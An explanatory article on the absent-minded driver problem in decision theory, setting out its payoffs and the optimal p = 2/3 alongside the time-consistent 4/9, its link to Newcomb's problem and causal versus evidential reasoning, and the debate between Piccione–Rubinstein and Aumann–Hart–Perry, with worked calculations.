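# Newcomb-like decision problems caused by the agent's own forgetting

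## The absent-minded driver and the background it needs

The absent-minded driver is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. In this problem, an agent may face the same choice twice, and each time it cannot remember whether it has faced the choice before. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the problem in 1997. Game theorists, philosophers and computer scientists almost all agree on the plan the driver should make before he sets out, but they still disagree about how he should reason on the road. By then he wants the same things as before and has arguably learned nothing unexpected, yet a natural calculation implies that he should depart from the plan.

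The problem also resembles Newcomb's problem, the standard puzzle about choices that are correlated with something they do not cause. The driver will choose the same way at both points because he is the same person reasoning from the same evidence, but his choice at one does not cause his choice at the other. His poor memory is enough to produce this correlation, without the almost superhumanly skilled predictor that Newcomb's problem requires.

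### The story and the plan

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home (payoff 4), he has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area (payoff 0). If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway (payoff 1). The man knows he is absent-minded. At an intersection, he cannot remember whether he has already passed one, so he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out outside aids, such as moving a pebble across the dashboard to keep count. They suggest that readers who doubt a driver could lose count at two intersections imagine the seventeenth instead.

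The payoffs are utilities, so only their relative spacing matters. If the disastrous area is worth 0, the motel 1 and home 4, the driver is indifferent between the motel for certain and a gamble with a 1/4 chance of home and a 3/4 chance of the disastrous area.

If the driver has nothing to randomise with, he has only two plans. If he plans to exit, he exits at the first intersection and ends in the disastrous area. If he plans to continue, he continues at both and ends at the motel. To get home, he would have to continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, and he has no way to arrange that. So his best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1, while a driver with an ordinary memory would get 4.

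Now give him a coin. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, imagines a whole selection of coins with different biases, one of which the driver tosses at each intersection he reaches to decide whether to exit. Let p be the probability of continuing. He lands in the disastrous area with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

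0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so this point is its peak, with an expected payoff of 4 × 2/3 − 3 × 4/9 = 4/3. A fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1.25, and any p strictly between 1/3 and 1 does better than going to the motel for certain. The improvement comes with a good deal of risk, since at p = 2/3 the driver still ends up in the disastrous area on one trip in three and gets home on only two trips in nine.

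In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) distinguish the planning stage, at the bar, from the action stage, at an intersection. A strategy is *planning-optimal* (economists also say *ex ante* optimal) if it has the highest expected payoff as judged before the problem begins. For the driver with coins, the planning-optimal strategy is p = 2/3.

### Information sets and kinds of forgetting

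Game theorists draw a problem like this as a tree. Each point where the agent must act is a node, each available action is a branch, and every complete course of events ends in a payoff. The driver's tree has two nodes, one for each intersection. At the first, one branch ends in the disastrous area and the other leads to the second intersection, where one branch leads home and the other to the motel.

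The tree's branches don't show how much the driver can tell about where he is, so game theorists also group the decision points into *information sets*, each made up of points that the agent cannot tell apart when it acts. The driver's two intersections form a single information set. He knows the whole tree and knows that he is at one of the two intersections. He can form a belief about which one is more likely, but he cannot plan a different action for each.

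Piccione and Rubinstein define forgetting using an agent's *experience* at each decision point, which is the sequence of information sets it has come to and actions it has taken on the way there. An agent has *perfect recall* if its experience is the same at any two points in the same information set. Otherwise it has *imperfect recall*, meaning that it loses information it once had about its past observations or actions. At the first intersection, the driver's experience is simply that he has come to an intersection. At the second, he has come to an intersection, continued, and come to an intersection again. His recall is imperfect because these experiences differ even though both intersections are in the same information set.

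Piccione and Rubinstein called the driver's condition *absentmindedness*, the special case of imperfect recall in which one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. The driver doesn't know which intersection he is at. Most forgetting is milder, as when someone turns left or right, forgets which, and then has to turn again. Her recall is also imperfect, but she knows that this is her second turn, and no course of events takes her through the same information set twice.

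An agent can fail to tell decision points apart without any lapse of memory in the everyday sense. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver might remember sixteen intersections perfectly and still fail to work out that the one in front of him is the seventeenth. Someone may also have designed the agent to forget. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) describe an automated assistant that takes over from a human driver after a major error. It must judge how well that person generally drives, but for privacy reasons it may not store anything about them. They also mention programs that run as many copies with no shared data, so one copy cannot know what another has seen or done. The same analysis covers all these cases because the decision tree records only which points the agent can tell apart.

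### One toss at the bar or one at each intersection

A driver who tosses a coin at each intersection is following a *behavioural strategy*, which assigns a probability to each action at each information set. The agent makes a fresh, independent draw at every visit. In a *mixed strategy*, the agent instead randomly draws one complete plan of action at the start and follows it.

The driver gains nothing from a mixed strategy, in which he picks a complete plan at random before leaving the bar. His plans are "always exit", worth 0, and "always continue", worth 1, so picking "always continue" with probability q has an expected payoff of q. In general, an average over plans can't exceed the best of them. To get home he must continue at the first intersection and exit at the second, but a single toss at the bar commits him to the same action at both. If he instead makes a fresh toss at each intersection,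 his actions can differ by chance.

| Plan | Chance of disastrous area | Chance of home | Chance of motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin, one toss at the bar | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fair coin, a toss at each intersection | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| p = 2/3, a toss at each intersection | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

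Other forgetful agents can do better with a single toss. Suppose the person who turns twice and forgets her first turn wants to go left both times half the time and right both times the other half. She can achieve this by tossing once at the start to choose between the two complete plans. If she tosses separately at each turn, the independent draws will sometimes send her left and then right. *Application of the EWL protocol to decision problems with imperfect recall* (2010) states that, in general, the two ways of randomising can produce the same outcomes under perfect recall, while under imperfect recall some outcomes are open to only one of them.

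The repeat visit also produces the p² in the driver's payoff. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer road with three indistinguishable intersections, where exiting at the third pays 10, passing all three pays 1, and exiting any earlier pays nothing. The expected payoff is then 10p²(1 − p) + p³, which reaches a maximum of about 1.83 at p = 20/27 (about 0.74), compared with 1 for always continuing. The same kind of forgetting again makes the coin valuable. Isbell proved in 1957 that only absentmindedness can make fresh tosses strictly better than every plan without them.

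### Newcomb's problem and the twins

The philosopher Robert Nozick first published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In the usual version, an agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A powerful predictor has already predicted the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) also uses this version.

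Two theories of rational choice give different answers here. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) evaluates an act by what the agent should expect on learning that she has done it. She should expect $1,000,000 on learning that she has taken one box and $1,000 on learning that she has taken both, so EDT recommends taking one. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would cause. By the time she chooses, the opaque box is already full or empty, and nothing she does will change that. Taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 better off either way, so CDT recommends taking both.

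The predictor need not be infallible. Cooper and colleagues work through a case with 75 per cent accuracy, in which one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff under evidential decision theory, at $750,000 against $251,000 for two-boxing. The causal argument for two-boxing does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives a blunt reply from each side. One-boxers reply that people who take one box tend to walk away rich, while two-boxers reply that anyone who does so after the boxes are closed has given up $1,000 for nothing.

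Before the predictor acts, the agent would want to commit to one-boxing, at least if she could do so early enough to influence the prediction. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still take both boxes when the time comes. So under a single theory of choice, it can be rational to commit to a policy in advance and also rational to depart from it later.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, which Cooper and colleagues trace to Steven Brams (1975) and David Lewis (1979), another person takes the predictor's place. The police have caught identical twins who reason very similarly. Each twin separately chooses whether to cooperate by keeping silent or defect by testifying against the other. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A causal decision theorist defects because doing so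 adds 2 whatever the other twin does. An evidential decision theorist reasons that her twin will very probably do what she does, so she compares the 3 she gets if both cooperate with the 2 she gets if both defect, and cooperates.

Both stories are *Newcomb-like problems*, in which something that matters depends on the agent's choice but is not caused by it, so CDT and EDT can disagree.

### What the driver shares with them

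The driver has no twin, but he may reach a second intersection in exactly the state of mind he was in at the first. Schwarz argues that whatever reasoning and evidence lead the driver to pick a certain coin at the first intersection will still be available at the second, so he will pick the same coin there. This assumes that he cannot choose his coin at random and that his reasoning does not slip between intersections. His choice of coin (the value of p) is the same at both, but the tosses are independent, and he gets home only when they come out differently.

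Schwarz also notes that the coin picked at one intersection depends probabilistically, but not causally, on the coin picked at the other. Suppose the driver planned to use p = 2/3 but, at an intersection, considers using a fair coin instead. If he reasons evidentially, he should treat choosing the fair coin as evidence that he chooses it at both intersections, and calculate its value accordingly. If he reasons causally, he will naturally hold his choice at the other intersection fixed, because his decision here has no effect on it. The two methods can give different values for the same coin. This difference doesn't arise when he plans at the bar, because a plan he makes there and then follows causes his choices at both intersections. Evidential and causal theorists can therefore agree on 2/3 as the plan but disagree about what he should do at an intersection.

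According to Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an encyclopedia entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the correlation between the two decisions "arises just from the agent's imperfect memory", whether that means amnesia or limited storage space. Nobody outside is predicting the agent, which is much of the problem's appeal for people who work on Newcomb's problem. People often set Newcomb's problem aside by saying that no such predictor exists, but that reply would not help if causal reasoning failed for the driver. *Can we hybridize Absent-Minded Driver with Death in Damascus?* describes the hope of finding such a failure without mind-reading, cloning or prediction.

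The likeness is only partial, because the driver's choice at the first intersection determines whether he reaches the second. In Newcomb's problem the agent's choice has no effect on the contents of the opaque box, and neither twin's choice affects what the other does. The driver never reaches the second intersection if he always exits, always reaches it if he always continues, and reaches it on two trips in three if he continues with probability p = 2/3. His choice at the first intersection is therefore evidence about how he would choose at the second and also a cause of whether he has to choose there.

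Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, explain why this is awkward for the standard account of choice under uncertainty, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. On that account, an agent is uncertain which of several mutually exclusive states of the world obtains, and its act does not influence which of them is actual. The driver is uncertain whether he is at the first intersection or the second. These states are not independent of his act, because how he acts influences how likely he is ever to be at the second. They are not mutually exclusive either, since every trip that includes the second intersection also includes the first. It is disputed whether a problem with this extra causal link is strictly a Newcomb problem, but the driver's two choices still match, and CDT and EDT disagree about how to treat that match.

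### From Kuhn to the four views

The mathematician Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, in his work on games in tree form, before the driver problem was posed. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, game theorists then mostly ignored imperfect recall. Isbell was an early exception. In 1957 he interpreted it without assuming that any individual forgets. The decision maker is an organisation whose many members share the same interests and act at different times. Members in different situations act on the same instructions, either because headquarters has to keep its instructions simple or because the members cannot communicate. A strategy is the collection of these instructions. On this reading, the driver at the two intersections corresponds to two employees who behave alike because they follow the same instructions.

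Piccione and Rubinstein's paper appeared in the July 1997 issue of *Games and Economic Behavior*. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists nine papers in that issue, from theirs to their reply to the others. In the reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they remark that their original paper was about ambiguities in how game theorists model decisions and that the driver was not its centre, though they had expected the driver to get most of the attention. Most of the respondents found some way to make 2/3 the right choice on the road as well as at the bar, but they relied on incompatible assumptions. Itzhak Gilboa, for instance, dropped the planning stage and treated the driver as two separate agents, while Joseph Halpern kept the plan and let the driver reconsider it only at the first intersection.

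Philosophers later studied the problem alongside Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what someone should believe on waking if she may have woken before and forgotten it. This showed that the disagreement about the driver is partly about what he should believe about his position and partly about whether he should reason evidentially or causally. In *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), Schwarz combined two answers to the question about belief with evidential and causal decision theory and found that each of the four combinations gave a different solution.

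The debate has four main positions. Piccione and Rubinstein hold that the driver at an intersection faces a conflict between two reasonable principles, keeping to a good plan when nothing relevant has changed and maximising expected payoff given one's present beliefs. Aumann, Hart and Perry hold that there is no paradox, because the driver controls only what he does at the intersection where he is, and the planning-optimal choice is still optimal once he takes his conduct at the other intersection as given. Schwarz (2008) defends a third view, close to evidential decision theory, that a driver who picks a coin at one intersection should count himself as picking it for every intersection he reaches. Wei Dai (2009), in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argues for a simpler approach in which the driver remembers or recomputes the plan that was best from the start and carries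 it out, without asking how likely he is to be at either intersection.

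## The view that the plan and the reasoning on the road conflict

Piccione and Rubinstein first describe the conflict for a driver who has no coins. His best plan is always to continue. When he comes to an intersection, it seems reasonable for him to give each of the two a probability of 1/2, because a driver who always continues passes both on every trip. If he exits now, he is equally likely to end up in the disastrous area (0) or at home (4), for an expected payoff of 2. If he keeps to the plan, he gets 1, so it seems he should exit.

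But nothing has happened that the driver did not expect. He knew at the bar that he would come to an intersection without knowing which one it was, and he still wants the same things. Economists know many cases in which people depart from their plans, usually because their tastes change or because they learn how some chance event turned out. Here, as Piccione and Rubinstein point out, the only thing that happens between planning and acting is that the time to act arrives.

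Their two principles therefore conflict. He continues if he keeps to a good plan because nothing relevant has changed, but exits if he maximises his expected payoff given what he now believes.

The case for exiting also undermines itself. A driver who is about to exit may reason that he would have exited at any earlier intersection too, so he would no longer be on the highway. He must therefore be at the first intersection, where exiting is the worst choice, and he should continue. But if he is someone who continues, he is again equally likely to be at either intersection, and exiting again looks better. Without a coin to randomize his choice, he has no strategy that still looks best once he has worked out what it implies about where he is. If he acted on the first calculation every time, he would exit at the first intersection on every trip and get 0.

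### The conflict with coins

Now the driver has his coins and plans to continue with probability p = 2/3. At an intersection he reconsiders. Let a be the probability he gives to being at the first intersection. From there, using p for the rest of the trip is worth p² + 4p(1 − p), just as it was at the bar. From the second intersection he has only one more choice to make, and p is worth p + 4(1 − p). His expected payoff is therefore

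a[p² + 4p(1 − p)] + (1 − a)[p + 4(1 − p)].

The slope of this expression in p is 7a − 3 − 6ap, so the best value of p is (7a − 3)/(6a) if a is greater than 3/7. Otherwise, he should exit for certain.

A driver who uses p = 2/3 reaches the second intersection on two of every three trips, so three of every five intersections he comes to are first ones. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore set a = 3/5, which makes 1/3 the best value of p. Switching to p = 1/3 has an expected payoff of 9/5, compared with 8/5 for staying with the plan.

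If the driver is at the first intersection, the switch lowers his expected payoff from 4/3 to 1. If he is at the second, it raises it from 2 to 3. He weights the loss of 1/3 by 3/5 and the gain of 1 by 2/5, which leaves the net gain of 1/5. But a driver who reasons like this at every intersection will already have switched at the first, so he would be using p = 1/3 for the whole trip, which is worth only 1 at the start. On this formula, only values of p strictly between 0 and 2/3 look better than the plan. Exiting for certain is worth 8/5, the same as the plan, although Milano and Perea describe the driver as tempted to do it.

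The formula gives 2/3 only when a = 1, that is, when the driver is sure he has not yet passed an intersection, so any lower value of a produces the conflict. Piccione and Rubinstein find such certainty unreasonable in someone who passes the first intersection on most of his trips. They also discuss another rule for forming the belief, which also puts a below 1 and so leaves the conflict in place.

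The conflict can also arise when the best plan involves no randomising. In another of their examples, an agent chooses left or right twice without being able to tell the two occasions apart, and then makes a third choice that it can tell apart from them. Going left all three times has a payoff of 1, going left and then right twice has a payoff of 3, and every other sequence has a payoff of 0. The best plan is to go left every time, and randomising doesn't improve on it. But when the agent faces the repeated choice, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to each occasion, so going right from then on has an expected payoff of 1.5, which is higher than the plan's payoff of 1.

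The driver values even his original plan more highly on the road, at 8/5 at an intersection compared with 4/3 at the bar. Grove and Halpern, responding in the 1997 journal issue, observed that he would consider 4/3 a fair offer for the trip at the bar but refuse it at the first intersection. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replace the driver with a passenger who makes no decisions, in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection. They argue that under absentmindedness, probabilities may change without new information. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) also accepts that the driver's evaluation changes, but argues that he only appears to be in danger of abandoning his strategy. A critic can therefore agree with Piccione and Rubinstein that the driver's beliefs change and still deny that this gives him a reason to switch.

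### The only time-consistent strategy

Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy *time-consistent* if the agent, at any information set it reaches, would not want to switch to another strategy for the rest of the problem. The agent's beliefs at that point must be consistent with the original strategy. Under perfect recall, a strategy is time-consistent exactly when it is planning-optimal, but this equivalence fails for the driver.

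To find a time-consistent strategy, look for a value of p that the driver would choose again, given the belief that p itself produces. If he always uses p, he comes to the second intersection p times for each time he comes to the first, so a = 1/(1 + p). Putting this into (7a − 3)/(6a) gives (4 − 3p)/6. The strategy is stable if this equals p:

(4 − 3p)/6 = p, so 4 = 9p and p = 4/9.

The only strategy the driver would not want to change is 4/9, where a = 9/13. From 2/3 he wants to move to 1/3, as before. If he then took 1/3 to be what he had been doing all along, he would put a at 3/4 and prefer 1/2, and from 1/2 he would prefer 5/12. Repeating this reasoning brings his preferred strategy closer and closer to 4/9.

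At the start of the trip, however, p = 4/9 has an expected payoff of 4 × 4/9 − 3 × 16/81 = 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with 4/3 (36/27) for the planning-optimal strategy. A driver who insists on a strategy he will not want to revise therefore gives up one ninth of the best expected payoff.

### What the driver controls

The result depends on what the driver can change in the formula. When he compares values of *p*, he holds *a* fixed. The encyclopedia entry *absentminded driver* explains that he is either already at the second intersection or he isn't, and adopting a new policy now cannot change that. But *p* occurs twice in the payoff from the first intersection, once for the present toss and once for the next. So he assumes that he controls his choice on this visit and any later one, but not on an earlier one.

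Piccione and Rubinstein's definition presumes that the driver can commit himself for the rest of the road, and they remark that this expectation is naive if he knows that he may revise the plan again. *Don't fool yourself to believe you won't fool yourself again* (Segal, 2000) proposes a solution along these lines, in which the driver counts the utility he will actually have, not the utility he should have. A driver who forgets the intersection he has just passed might well also forget a resolution he made there. In *Modeling Limited Memory*, a chapter of his book on bounded rationality, Rubinstein notes that the standard model does not specify whether an agent can remember the strategy it chose, or whether it will recall having changed it.

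An exercise in the same chapter describes a setting in which the driver's calculation is correct. An employer gives the driver his instructions and falls asleep. At each intersection there is a small chance that the employer wakes, without knowing where he is, and can change the instructions. He wakes at most once. Rubinstein leaves the answer to the reader. If the instructions are to use p = 2/3, about three wakings in five happen at the first intersection, so an employer who wakes should change them to 1/3, which gains 1/5 on average. He would also have endorsed the change before the trip, since "use 2/3, but 1/3 if I wake" is better than "use 2/3 whatever happens".

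In that setting there is no conflict, because revisions are rare and the old instructions did govern whatever came before. The driver, by contrast, deliberates at every intersection he reaches, and any reason he has to switch at the second he also had at the first. This seems to make the calculation easy to get wrong, more than his forgetting itself does.

### A test for a program

In their 1997 reply to the other papers, Piccione and Rubinstein give another version of the paradox. Suppose a program takes the three payoffs as input and returns the rational value of p, and the driver runs it at every intersection. After seeing the result, he can type Y to go ahead with the program's strategy, or N to erase the program and replace it with one that automatically continues with some fixed probability p* whenever he reaches an intersection.

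If the program returns 2/3 and the driver believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, then a = 3/5, and typing N has the higher expected payoff for every p* between 0 and 2/3. This is surprising because the program has already worked out the rational strategy, so one would expect a rational driver to type Y whatever p* is. The only result that never gives him a reason to type N is 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein do not conclude that 4/9 is the rational strategy. They say it is easy to find a test that 4/9 fails. They don't give one, but the same offer made at the bar is such a test, because a driver there whose program returns 4/9 should type N if p* is 2/3.

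The driver can change what happens at the second intersection by erasing the program at the first, which weakens the objection that one visit cannot control another. His belief about where he is seems less secure. If he is inclined to type N now, he has reason to think he would have typed N before, and in that case he would not be facing the offer again. So he must be at the first intersection, where 2/3 is better than any p* and he should type Y. The same circular reasoning arises in the case without coins, and Piccione and Rubinstein avoid it by assuming that he typed Y earlier.

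### Two ways out

Piccione and Rubinstein consider two resolutions and adopt neither. One divides the driver into selves. In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz had analysed people who depart from their plans as collections of selves that cannot control what later selves do. Economists usually assign one self to each information set, but the driver has only one information set, so Piccione and Rubinstein assign one self to each intersection. If the self at the current intersection assumes that his "twin-self" will continue with probability 2/3 regardless of what he does now, he finds exiting and continuing equally good and has no reason to depart from the plan.

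In *Modeling Limited Memory*, Rubinstein doubts that this solves the paradox. The solution rests on an assumption about control that no principle of rationality supports, since people can often decide now what they will do later. The assumption can also keep people in bad plans. For example, someone who has to choose a password and later repeat it may be stuck with the less rewarding of two passwords, because neither the earlier nor the later self gains by changing alone.

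The other resolution is to give up maximising expected payoff in problems where the agent's position depends on its own acts, since Savage assumed that states of the world do not depend on acts. On this view, the driver has no reason to rely on the figure of 9/5, which was computed with a method made for other problems. Piccione and Rubinstein do not propose a replacement for that method.

They have no such hesitation about the plan, and write that committing to the planning-optimal strategy is "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Their paradox concerns the reasoning of a driver who has made the right plan but reconsiders it at an intersection. It is not an argument for driving home with p = 4/9.

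### The reply to the critics

By the time Piccione and Rubinstein replied, several critics had proposed ways to reconcile the optimal plan with the driver's reasoning on the road. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, weakened the time-consistency requirement so that every optimal plan met it, but some inefficient plans then met it too. Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argued that theorists can and should describe decision problems so that no course of events passes through an information set twice. Piccione and Rubinstein sorted these responses by whether the driver has a planning stage and by what he controls on the road.

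| Analysis | Planning stage? | What the driver can change at an intersection | Resulting p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccione and Rubinstein, with coins | Yes | This action and all later ones | 4/9 |
| Aumann, Hart and Perry | Yes | This action only | 2/3 |
| Battigalli | Yes | This action, and actions at information sets the plan would never reach | 2/3 |
| Halpern | Yes | The whole strategy, but only at the first intersection | 2/3 |
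| Gilboa | No | This action only | 2/3 |

Piccione and Rubinstein are not surprised that the paradox disappears once somebody fixes the assumptions, but they dispute something in each of the four analyses whose answer is 2/3. Halpern's driver, for example, may infer from his wish to change the plan that he is at the first intersection, since he would have changed it at the first opportunity. If so, they ask why he should not also infer something from not wanting to change it.

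Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anybody would think about the drive as Gilboa does, as a game between two agents, either of whom may be the first to act. They point out that the new game has a solution in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, because half the time the agent who continues comes first and the other then takes the exit that leads home. No strategy in the original problem can achieve that. They disagree less with Battigalli. They agree that his restriction suits a team whose members cannot communicate well, but argue that an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery may still be able to tell them whether to fire.

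Aumann, Hart and Perry had complained that nobody had produced an explicit scenario in which the paradox occurs. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it would be equally hard to produce the barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves. The comparison seems a little hasty, since the barber cannot exist and the driver, on their own account, only has a poor memory. Their argument about coins is stronger. The critics had thought the version without coins was of little interest, but Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is at full strength there. What is rational depends on the available options, and it is not at all obvious that a driver has a random device. Without one he cannot use p = 2/3, so showing that 2/3 is stable does not help him.

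According to the reply, two other respondents, Kenneth Binmore and Barton Lipman, argued that a strategy other than the planning-optimal one can be reasonable. Lipman describes an approach in which the driver assumes that the strategy he picks at an intersection will also apply at any later one, which leads to 4/9. In *More Absentmindedness*, Lipman (1997) also objects to the idea of "one true way" to model how an agent with imperfect recall sees its situation, and Piccione and Rubinstein fully agree.

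Piccione and Rubinstein conclude that the usual model of a decision problem leaves out details that matter here. It does not specify whether there is a planning stage, whether the agent can randomise, whether it can change its strategy along the way and then change it again, or which decisions it can make, including decisions about when to decide. Under perfect recall these details do not affect what is optimal, so theorists had little reason to ask about them. For the driver they determine the result. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore think that several analyses of his problem are reasonable, and that theorists can at most clarify the logic of each.

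Piccione and Rubinstein do not accept that their critics' view is the only one available. Aumann, Hart and Perry had written that it would take a "mysterious psychic process" for the driver at one intersection to control what he does at another. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in reply what process would lead the driver to believe that a change in what he does now is an isolated event that gives no evidence about what he will do later, when he knows that he may soon face identical circumstances.

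## The view that each visit controls only its own action

Aumann, Hart and Perry give the driver less control than Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation does. On their view, he decides only what to do at his current intersection, and once he sees this, he has no reason to change his plan. They grant in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that he has different things to consider at the bar and on the road, but deny that these considerations conflict.

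Aumann, Hart and Perry start from three premises, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their reply. The first is that a driver at one intersection can determine his action only there, and not at the other intersection, "where he isn't". The second is that whatever reasoning holds at one intersection also holds at the other. The third is that the driver knows this.

Aumann, Hart and Perry resolve the apparent conflict between these premises by using them at different steps. The driver first assumes that he continues with some probability q at the other intersection, which he can't control from here, and works out what is best at this one. He then remembers that he reasons the same way at both, so he accepts an answer only if it matches the q he started from. A strategy that passes this test is *action-optimal*, meaning that it is best at the present visit, given that the agent follows the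 same strategy at every other visit.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already described this test in their original paper. They called it the modified multiself approach and credited conversations with Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson with helping to shape it. Their version divides the driver into one self per visit. So the two camps agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether this is the only sensible way to think at an intersection.

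### Which strategies pass

Suppose the driver continues with probability q at the other visit. As before, his chance of being at the first intersection is then 1/(1 + q). If he is there, exiting gets him 0. Continuing gets him 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, because his next toss will use q whatever he does now. If he is at the second intersection, exiting gets him 4 and continuing gets him 1. Weighting these payoffs by his chances of being at each intersection gives

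exit now: 4q/(1 + q)

continue now: (4 − 2q)/(1 + q).

The two are equal when 4q = 4 − 2q, or q = 2/3. His chance of being at the first intersection is then 3/5. Exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, and continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Every probability of continuing on this visit therefore has the same expected payoff, so a driver who planned to use 2/3 gains nothing by changing it on this visit.

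No other value is stable in this way:

| q at the other visit | Chance of being at the first intersection | Exit now | Continue now | Best action now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Continue |
| 4/9 | 9/13 | 1.23 | 2.15 | Continue |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 2 | Continue |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Either |
| 3/4 | 4/7 | 1.71 | 1.43 | Exit |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | Exit |

A driver who seldom continues is probably at the first intersection, and if he gets past it he will probably take the exit that leads home, so he should continue. A driver who nearly always continues may well be at the second intersection already, and if he isn't, he will probably miss the exit he wants anyway, so he should exit. In both cases he should do the opposite of what he usually does. Continuing and exiting are equally good only at q = 2/3. At q = 4/9, the only time-consistent strategy on Piccione and Rubinstein's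 definition, continuing is much better than exiting.

If a driver uses probability p at this visit and q at the other, his total expected payoff is (4p + 4q − 6pq)/(1 + q). Arbital gives its slope in p as (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). The slope does not depend on p, so the best p is 0 or 1 unless the slope is zero, which happens at q = 2/3. The driver is then indifferent between all values of p, which some critics count against the view. It also follows that a driver who cannot randomize has no action-optimal strategy.

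The method does not depend on the particular payoffs. If there is another motel at the first exit, so that exiting there pays 1 instead of 0, then exiting now is worth (1 + 4q)/(1 + q) and continuing is still worth (4 − 2q)/(1 + q). These are equal at q = 1/2. Planning at the bar gives the same answer, because the expected payoff is 1 + 3p − 3p², which is highest at p = 1/2. Schwarz mistakenly wrote in a footnote to his 2008 draft that no coin meets the conditions in this case.

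The same footnote contains a better objection, which is that the conditions identify a best coin but do not rank the rest. Suppose a driver has only a fair coin and one that lands on "continue" nine times in ten. If he plans at the bar, he can see that the fair coin is better, because it is worth 1.25 and the other 1.17. But neither coin is action-optimal, so he cannot use the conditions to choose between them.

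### A causal choice with a thirder's belief

The calculation combines a rule for belief with a rule for choice. The rule for belief is *thirding*, which weights each possible present moment by how often the agent reaches it. Here the first intersection gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of q. (The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, where the same rule gives 1/3.) The rule for choice is causal decision theory, since the driver asks what his present toss would cause and holds fixed what he does at the other intersection.

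Schwarz remarks in *Lost memories and useless coins* that neither Aumann, Hart and Perry nor Piccione and Rubinstein mention the connection to causal and evidential decision theory in their 1997 papers. But that connection makes it easier to state how their views differ. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver holds only his earlier toss fixed, while Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver also holds his next one fixed.

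Causal reasoning alone is not enough to justify the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that 2/3 fails the test if the driver forms his belief by their alternative rule, *Z-consistency*. Under that rule, he keeps the prior probability of each whole trip and divides it equally among the intersections on that trip. With p = 2/3, he exits at the first intersection on one trip in three, and the remaining probability of 2/3 is split evenly between the two intersections. His probability of being at the first is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Exiting is then worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, while continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so he would want to continue for certain.

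### Why the best plan always passes

The driver's planning-optimal and action-optimal strategies coincide, and not because of the particular payoffs. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every planning-optimal strategy passes the test in any decision problem of the kind they study, and Aumann and colleagues also call this a general phenomenon.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a planning-optimal strategy sometimes uses an action that looks worse, on the present visit, than some alternative at the same information set. A revised plan moves a tiny probability ε from the worse action to the better one at every visit. This changes nothing on almost all runs and changes the action at one visit on a few. The chance that it changes two visits on the same run is of the order of ε², which is negligible when ε is small enough. The effect on the expected payoff is therefore very nearly a sum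 over visits, in which each term is the chance of reaching that visit times the gain from changing the action there and nowhere else.

Thirding uses these chances as its weights, scaled to add up to 1. If an agent with those beliefs expects to do better by changing its action at one visit, the small change of plan would have been an improvement from the start, so the original plan was not the best one.

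For example, if the driver continues with probability p = 2/3, replacing an exit with a continuation gains 2 at the first intersection, which he always reaches, and loses 3 at the second, which he reaches two times in three. The expected gain and loss are both 2, so no small change of plan helps. If p = 1/2, the expected gain at the first intersection is 2.5 and the expected loss at the second is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. The difference of 1 is the slope of his expected payoff, 4p − 3p², at p = 1/2, so he should have planned to continue more often.

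This also partly explains the 8/5. The trip is worth 4/3, and a driver on the road who values it at 8/5 is counting the longer trips twice. But the test only compares one action with another, and he needs the double counting for that comparison because a change of plan would affect a long trip in two places.

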